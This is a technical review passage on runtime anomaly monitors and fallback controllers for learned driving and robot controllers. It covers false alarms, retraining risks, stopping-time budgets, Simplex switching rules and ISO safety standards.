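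Even with perfect data, an input monitor can't be expected to detect a controller's mistake on an input that looks ordinary. A gearbox test by Cai and colleagues comes close to this case, and its vibration signals resemble a state-tracking controller's inputs more than camera images do. They trained a network to recognise gearbox faults under low load. Under high load, the network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%, but the reconstruction changed very little, and the area under the ROC curve for reconstruction error was only 0.58. A score based on the distance between the latent code and the centre of the predicted fault class reached 0.70.

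Detecting such failures requires information about the controller or the vehicle, such as the disagreement in a deep ensemble.

### Rare but safe situations

An autoencoder trained mostly on straight roads reconstructs sharp bends poorly, even if the controller takes them without trouble. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella identify this imbalance in the training data as the main cause of SelfOracle's false alarms. The steering network may also generalise better than the monitor. In their study, the network learned from ten laps per track with artificially varied images, while the monitor's VAE learned from a single lap of unvaried images, because the researchers did not want it to reconstruct disturbed images well.

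Their repair uses data from the field. When the monitor flags a frame, the software checks how well the car is driving, either by its distance from the centre of the road (at most 0.5 or 1.5 metres, depending on the track) or by the steering network's uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout. If the car is driving well, the software treats the alarm as probably false and keeps the frame for retraining. No person has to label the images, since an autoencoder's target is the image itself. The retraining minimises a weighted sum:

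Σ wᵢ · ||xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))||²

The weight wᵢ of each image is its earlier reconstruction error, so badly rebuilt images count for more.

On three simulated tracks in sunshine, retraining a VAE with a 16-number code reduced probable false alarms from an average of 149 frames per track to 3. With a two-number code, retraining reduced them by only 54% to 65%, depending on the training loss, probably because the code is too small to represent the rare scenes. In rain, retraining with the 16-number code raised the detection rate three seconds before a failure from 73% to 91% and precision from 70% to 90%.

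Detection improved, which is surprising because retraining was meant to lower the scores. The threshold may also have changed, since the text says the researchers kept the old one but the results table refers to a fixed false alarm rate. Some of the improvement could also come from the 50 extra rounds of training, because the study has no comparison with unweighted retraining of the same length.

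### Gradual change and the risk of learning hazards

Normal driving conditions also change over time as seasons pass, cameras age and roads are resurfaced, so a fixed autoencoder produces more and more false alarms. Stocco and Tonella intend their method for this problem too, but they retrained the monitor only on sunny drives like the original ones. Their false alarm results therefore show that the method can correct an imbalance in the data, but don't show whether it can adapt to a lasting change.

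Retraining can also make the monitor worse on familiar scenes. Weighted retraining changed the error by an average of 34 on images that the 16-number VAE originally rebuilt well, compared with alarm thresholds between 253 and 326.

A more serious risk is that the monitor learns to accept hazards. Stocco and Tonella warn that if the controller drives acceptably on inputs that should count as anomalous, retraining on them could make the monitor less sensitive to similar ones. They did not observe this, but it was unlikely to happen in sunny drives. For example, a car might get through light fog while staying near the centre of its lane. The software labels the alarms as false because the car was safe on that occasion, although its lane position doesn't show how close it came to failing. The retrained monitor then accepts light fog. The same can happen with slightly thicker fog, until the monitor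 raises no alarms in fog that the controller can't handle.

Keeping some older data in the training set, as Stocco and Tonella suggest, protects against forgetting, but a retrained monitor could still learn to accept hazards that appear in the new data. It would be safer to keep a fixed set of recorded hazards and reject any retrained monitor that no longer flags them. A person could also review new kinds of scene before they enter the training set.

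### Unfamiliar inputs that the controller handles well

Some alarms correctly flag an unusual input that poses no danger. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* using the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Their controller is a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Like a state-tracking network, it takes a few physical quantities as input: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

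The researchers changed gravity and the pole's length and mass in a cart-pole system, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. They counted the system as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They also estimated how likely each trajectory was, given the trajectories from the training environment. The likelihood was high only at the original setting and dropped sharply at many others, but the controller often still kept the pole upright. It handled changes in mass well, and stronger gravity and some pole lengths less well. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would therefore have raised many alarms while the system was safe.

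Lin and colleagues propose predicting whether the system will break a stated safety rule. A model forecasts the next states, and the monitor computes the smallest margin in the forecast:

ρ = min over the next 20 steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

A positive ρ means the forecast obeys the rule. For a car that must stay within 0.5 metres of its path, forecast lateral errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35 metres would give a margin of 0.15.

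The forecast can itself be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so the monitor puts an interval around ρ and adjusts it with adaptive conformal prediction:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − err_t)

Here δ is the acceptable share of intervals that miss the true margin, δ_t is the value used at step t, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The long-run share of misses approaches δ without any assumption about the data. If δ_t starts at 5%, that share is guaranteed to be within 9.6 percentage points of δ after 1,000 steps and within 0.3 points after 36,000 steps, or an hour at ten steps a second. The guarantee covers only the average, so misses could still cluster in the few seconds before a crash.

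Wide intervals cause more false alarms, so the monitor learns additional forecasting models for new conditions and selects among them while running. Lin and colleagues tested whether this approach could predict collisions between a one-tenth-scale car and fixed obstacles, and between a race car and moving ones. They report a high detection rate and a smaller loss of precision than with the adaptive intervals alone. However, they assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and every obstacle. If perception missed a lorry, the forecast would omit it too, so this method complements a camera monitor but can't replace it.

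### Checking familiarity and uncertainty together

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) combines an input check with an output check for networks that plan a car's path from a description of the road and nearby traffic. The input check estimates how common the scene is in the planner's latent space. The output check predicts collisions, departures from the road and deviation from human driving, accounting for how strongly the planner prefers its chosen path. The monitor treats a scene as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain.

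The combined monitor was tested with four planners on nuPlan, a large driving dataset. The rarer half of the scenario types, about 5% of the data, counted as out-of-distribution (OOD). In simulations where other road users react to the car, the monitor detected 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenes, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two simpler methods. The table breaks down the 90.5% by type of scene.

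| Scene | Planner's decision | Treated as | Contribution to the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | – |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | 1.2 points |
| OOD | Certain | Unsafe | 10.7 points |
| OOD | Uncertain | Unsafe | 78.6 points |

Scenes that are familiar but uncertain are rare, but they are important. In one, a planner hit another vehicle while turning left through dense traffic. A perfect OOD detector would have raised no alarm, because the planner's training data included this situation.

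In calculating the 90.5%, Wang and colleagues count every OOD scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drives through it without trouble. By this definition, most of the alarms on harmless inputs in the cart-pole test would have been correct. They also give no false alarm rate for the combined monitor, which matters because a monitor that flagged every scene would detect 100%. Used alone, the input check missed 61% of OOD scenes at a 5% false alarm rate per scene. The output check had to flag 58% of the scenes without a collision to detect 95% of collisions.

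Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason to doubt that better engineering will remove all such errors. They argue that a model can be uncertain about a familiar input, and that an unfamiliar input can have features similar to those of familiar ones, so neither uncertainty nor distance in feature space measures whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). They find that larger models, more data and combinations of the two kinds of score do not fix this problem, and that generative models also have fundamental limits. For a vehicle, a score that predicted collisions would be useful even if it classified OOD inputs badly. However, developing and testing such a score requires examples of failure, and monitors trained only on nominal driving were meant to avoid that requirement.

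## What should the vehicle do when the alarm sounds?

A vehicle can respond to an alarm by recording the event, warning a driver, slowing down, switching to a conventional controller or stopping. Stronger responses prevent more accidents when the alarm is correct but do more harm when it is false.

| Response | If the alarm is correct | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Engineers get useful data, but the vehicle has no protection | Wasted storage |
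| Warn the driver | The driver can take over | Annoyance, and a driver who may ignore later warnings |
| Slow down | More time to react and a shorter braking distance | Delay, and some danger in fast traffic |
| Switch controller | The learned controller's error stops | Usually poorer driving, and danger if the fallback cannot handle the current speed or position |
| Stop | The car may avoid a collision or hit more slowly | A car behind may hit it, or it may block a busy lane |

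Hard braking is the clearest danger. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) mention in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that it often leads to rear-end collisions in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. SelfOracle's VAE raised roughly 55 false alarms an hour in sunshine at its 5% setting, so a car that braked hard at each one would brake about once a minute. An alarm this unreliable could justify recording and perhaps gentle slowing, but an emergency stop needs a much lower false alarm rate or a second, independent sign of danger.

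### A time budget at 20 m/s

The distance a car covers between the start of a problem and standstill is

v · (detection delay + switching time) + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the last term to define when a braking controller can take over safely. The braking distance must be shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle at the moment of takeover, so the alarm has to come earlier still.

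The table uses a detection delay of one second, close to the slowest result in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking test. The switching time of 0.1 seconds comes from an example requirement in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). The deceleration is 8 m/s², near the limit on dry asphalt.

| Step | Time | Distance |
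|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| Switching | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Braking | 2.5 s | 25 m |
| Total | 3.6 s | 47 m |

On wet stone, where the tyres can slow the vehicle at only about 4.9 m/s², the total stopping distance rises to 63 metres. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 89 metres. A driver who takes three seconds to respond to a warning adds another 60 metres, so a warning may help when fog thickens slowly but not when an obstacle is 50 metres ahead.

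For a steering error, the sideways distance matters more. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If its wheelbase is 2.7 metres and a steering error of 0.5 degrees goes uncorrected, it drifts 0.78 metres during detection and switching. By then it is moving sideways at about 1.4 m/s, so it will cross the line before any fallback can stop the drift.

Computing time can use up the budget too. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put a VAE-based monitor on a small camera-guided robot with a conventional lane follower. The monitor used the divergence of the latent code as its score, as Ramakrishna and colleagues do, and stopped the wheels when it found an obstacle in the lane. The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In all five, the camera captured an image that scored above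 the threshold before the collision, but the monitor finished its calculation too late.

The monitor's median computing time was about 0.54 seconds (the paper prints 542 seconds, evidently meaning milliseconds). Before the collisions, it took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. The monitor finished each image before starting on the newest one, so an obstacle that appeared just after a calculation began could not be detected until almost two calculations later. In the slowest case, two successive calculations took 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s would travel 50 metres. A time budget therefore has to use the longest computing time instead of the median.

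Yuhas and colleagues had already set the threshold low enough that 20% of nominal images would exceed it. They project that lowering it further would prevent some collisions but make the robot stop more often when the obstacle was still at a safe distance.

### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) presents an early design in which a robot navigated with a camera and a neural network. An autoencoder checked whether each scene was familiar. If the scene was novel, the robot ignored the network and reverted to a cautious behaviour that was safe without it, so a false alarm mainly slowed the robot down. In familiar types of environment, the network let the robot travel 50% faster than the cautious behaviour alone. The robot could also safely collect images in novel environments for further training.

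A false alarm then only slows the robot down. If false alarms made it drive cautiously over a tenth of a familiar route, it would still be 43% faster than if it drove cautiously the whole way.

Richter and Roy argue that the robot can therefore operate anywhere, whether or not its training was appropriate. This is too optimistic because autoencoders can reconstruct some unfamiliar images well. The alarm would then not sound, and the robot would enter a novel place at full speed. A car also needs room to slow down before the cautious behaviour becomes safe.

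### Keeping an escape available

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that always leaves the vehicle room for a fallback maneuver. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short sequence of commands from a model of the vehicle, applies the first one and then plans again. At every step, the controller makes two plans. The normal plan relies on a network that estimates the vehicle's position from camera images. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain accurate if the network fails, such as speed. It must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which a simple rule keeps the vehicle safe without the camera. For a drone, these could be states in which it has landed in a suitable place.

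Both plans begin with the same command, so the vehicle never makes a move that leaves it without an escape. If there is no alarm at the next step, the controller plans again, and if there is one, the vehicle follows the rest of the last fallback plan. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where landing was forbidden. It kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once the controller had found a plan for landing on the far side. With a simpler controller that looked for an escape only after the camera system had failed, the drone came down on the road.

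The safety proof assumes an accurate vehicle model, disturbances within known limits and fallback measurements that are always correct. The alarm must also sound no later than the moment the network's error first exceeds a chosen bound. A wider bound triggers the fallback less often but makes normal driving more cautious.

To calibrate the alarm, Sinha and colleagues adapt Luo and colleagues' method for limiting missed detections. They record complete runs in which the true position is known, and note the monitor's score when the error first exceeds the bound in each run. The threshold is a low quantile of these scores. Each run contributes only one score, so the similarity between consecutive readings does not affect the guarantee. With n recorded failures,

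chance of a missed detection ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + shift

where δ is the chosen risk and "shift" measures how far the failures in operation differ from the recorded ones. With 50 failures, δ = 5% and no shift, the limit is about 7%. An overall limit of 5% requires more than 19 failures. The calibration therefore needs recorded failures, not just nominal driving.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The bound was 7 degrees for heading error and 1.3 metres for distance error. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900, some with rain, snow or darkness.

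The share of missed detections stayed within the limit at every setting. With each run counted as one case, the false alarm rate was close to zero even when the limit on misses was 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the fallback, it would have done so in over 80% of the runs in which the alarm sounded. Up to a fifth of the stops were not needed to keep the aircraft on the runway, although most of those alarms did detect an excessive error in the position estimate.

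This is one of the strongest results for reconstruction error in a control loop, but the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. Also, only the perception network was learned, and a conventional controller did the steering. Stopping is an easier way to reach safety for an aircraft alone on a runway than for a car on a motorway, where the recovery set might have to be the hard shoulder.

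### Planning for the worst case

A car can also keep driving after an alarm but stop relying on the learned predictions. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* describes SODA-MPC, which does this for a car approaching a pedestrian. An ensemble of small networks predicts the pedestrian's path, and the monitor's score is their disagreement, not a reconstruction error. While the score is low, the controller avoids the average predicted path. After an alarm, it avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. At 2 m/s, this area is a circle whose radius reaches 6 metres after three seconds.

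The researchers ran 20 simulations with each method. When the pedestrian behaved normally, the car got past the pedestrian in 60% of runs with SODA-MPC and 70% when it always trusted the ensemble. A car that always planned for the worst case consistently failed to reach its goal. When the pedestrian ran at the car to force a collision, SODA-MPC avoided every collision, while the car that trusted the ensemble did not. With so few runs, SODA-MPC's true collision rate could still be above 10%.

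In a separate check, measured per prediction, the monitor had a detection rate of 91.3% and a false alarm rate of 4.4%. With Trajectron++, a larger prediction network, the rates were 91.7% and 13.9%, measured per whole pedestrian trajectory.

A false alarm makes the car drive more cautiously without forcing it to stop, though according to the paper, the worst-case plan may be too cautious in dense traffic. The method also assumes that the car has the pedestrian's position and the maximum speed at which pedestrians can move. If the sensors fail to detect the pedestrian, either controller can avoid a collision only by luck.

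### Returning control and repeated switching

A Simplex architecture has a capable but unproven controller, a safer fallback and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule for each application.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, apply it to a delivery robot that follows a path. Their system is close to a state-tracking controller, with a network trained by reinforcement learning and a conventional path follower as the fallback. They first work out a safe region, the states from which the fallback can stabilise the robot and keep it within 1 metre of the path. The robot uses the learned controller only if two conditions hold:

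- its next predicted state lies in the safe region
- at least T_d seconds have passed since the last switch to the fallback.

Jäger and colleagues report that the robot stayed safe in simulation, with performance comparable to established methods, and that preliminary field tests support this. Their rule does not use an autoencoder. Reconstruction error could be another reason to switch, but it could not replace the safe-region check, because inputs may still look familiar when the fallback can no longer recover.

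The waiting time T_d, called the dwell time, prevents rapid switching between controllers. Without it, a car that takes ten readings a second could change controllers several times a second when the score hovers around the threshold. Each change can cause a jump in steering, and rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Setting a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away would also help.

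*SL1-Simplex* (2020), a design for regulating a car's speed, requires each controller to stay in charge for a minimum time after a switch. This could be dangerous when the alarm is about a learned trajectory controller. If the alarm sounded just after the learned controller had resumed, a minimum of one second would let it drive another 20 metres. It seems safer to delay only the return to the learned controller, as Jäger and colleagues do.

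Returning control to the learned controller is especially hard when the monitor's autoencoder reads both vehicle states and commands. The fallback steers differently from the learned controller, so the score may stay high after the hazard has passed. A low score doesn't show that it is safe to switch back either, because the fallback may have kept the vehicle away from states the learned controller handles badly. The monitor could check the command the learned controller would give at each moment instead of the fallback's command. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by never returning to normal operation during a run.

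A fallback may also fail with the learned controller if both depend on the same sensor. In *NeuroDOB*, for example, the conventional controller uses the same lateral and heading errors as the network. If the car's position estimate is wrong by a metre, that controller will follow the wrong line too. The fallback needs at least one source of information that the fault does not affect.

### A test car with two monitors

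*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras, laser scanners and a fallback whose perception is separate from the main system's. An anomaly monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to look for unfamiliar objects or behaviour in camera images. When it raises an alarm, the design calls for a switch from learned perception to simple geometric rules, which group laser points into shapes such as vehicles and pedestrians. The car can then drive on with restrictions or stop. It also records the scene for later training, and a remote operator can intervene.

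In a car-park test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path, a posture absent from the training data. The anomaly monitor raised an alarm, which triggered an emergency stop and a recording. After the system was retrained on that recording, the perception network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. The researchers report no emergency stop this time, but do not describe how the car's ordinary driving software responded to the person.

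A second monitor compares a camera network with a laser-scanner network. The researchers put a box with a picture of a car in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the laser-scanner network did not recognise a vehicle. The disagreement triggered an emergency stop once the box entered a zone calculated from the test car's speed and steering. The full design uses majority voting, but two networks have no majority when they disagree, so stopping was sensible.

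These tests show that the monitors can work with a real car's sensors and brakes. They do not measure error rates, and Aslam and colleagues had not yet tested the automatic switch to the geometric rules. Repeating the same scene after retraining provides no evidence about people in other unusual postures.

### When a better controller makes the monitor less effective

Retraining a controller changes which hazards are left for the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues studied this in CARLA with a learned driving network at five stages of training. Their monitor used conventional software and a separate laser scanner to detect obstacles and brake. They recorded drives without the monitor, then replayed them and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of those crashes it prevented.

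The table compares the second and fifth training stages. The "heavy traffic" rows have twice as many vehicles.

| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Heavy | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Heavy | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavy traffic, further training reduced the network's own crashes by 26%, but crashes with the monitor active rose by 18%, even though the monitor had not changed. The better network avoided many hazards that the monitor could have handled, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were too difficult for the monitor.

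This can make the vehicle more dangerous. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of crashes from easy hazards and 20% from hard ones.

| Controller | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Coverage | Remaining crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Fewer easy hazards | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Fewer easy, more hard hazards | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

Removing easy hazards reduces coverage but still makes the vehicle safer. The number of crashes rises only if some hard hazards become more common, for instance because the new controller drives faster. A reconstruction-based monitor could lose coverage in the same way. If engineers train a steering network to handle fog, a larger share of its remaining failures will occur on ordinary-looking images, which the autoencoder reconstructs well.

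Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, without estimating how often it does. Their simulated cars were far less safe than real ones. The replay method also prevented false alarms from causing crashes, although the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of safe time steps.

### Monitoring in the safety standards

The ISO 21448 standard covers hazards that arise when a driving function performs inadequately even though no component has failed. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, it calls for developers to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and to turn this into measurable test targets. It also calls for safety measures throughout the system's life. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion specification for AI in road vehicles, is more explicit about operation. It calls for continuous monitoring after deployment, a way to respond to unacceptable risks,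 and fresh approval of any modified AI system before release.

The manufacturer has these duties over the life of a fleet. A run-time monitor can supply recordings and alarm counts to help with them, but installing one does not fulfil the duties.

Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for a system that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. If confidence falls below 0.80, the system must request a driver alert and controlled deceleration within 0.1 seconds. It must also classify at least 99% of readings correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five readings a second, there are 180,000 readings in ten hours, so the 99% figure alone would allow 1,800 errors.

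A monitor's measured error rates can contribute to an estimate of the accident rate:

accidents per km = H · (1 − C) + F · p

Here H is the number of hazards per kilometre that would cause an accident without the monitor, and C is the monitor's coverage. F is the number of false alarms per kilometre, and p is the chance that responding to a false alarm causes an accident. Coverage is lower than the detection rate if the fallback sometimes fails. For example, if the monitor detects 95% of hazards and the fallback succeeds 90% of the time, coverage is about 86%.

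Abbaspour and colleagues use one undesired event per million kilometres as an example target. Suppose the learned controller creates 100 hazards per million kilometres. Coverage must then be at least 99% to meet the target, even if false alarms do no harm. With a perfect fallback, SelfOracle's 77% detection rate would still allow 23 accidents per million kilometres.

False alarms alone could also cause more accidents than the target allows. At 20 m/s, SelfOracle's lower rate of 2.4 false alarms an hour means one every 30 kilometres. If more than about one in 33,000 of the resulting stops caused an accident, the car would miss the target even with perfect coverage.

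In Terrosi and colleagues' results, this formula would have underestimated the accident rate by 39%, averaged over four traffic conditions, if engineers had combined the fifth-stage network's crash rate with the coverage measured at the second stage. So engineers have to measure coverage again with the complete vehicle whenever they change the controller.
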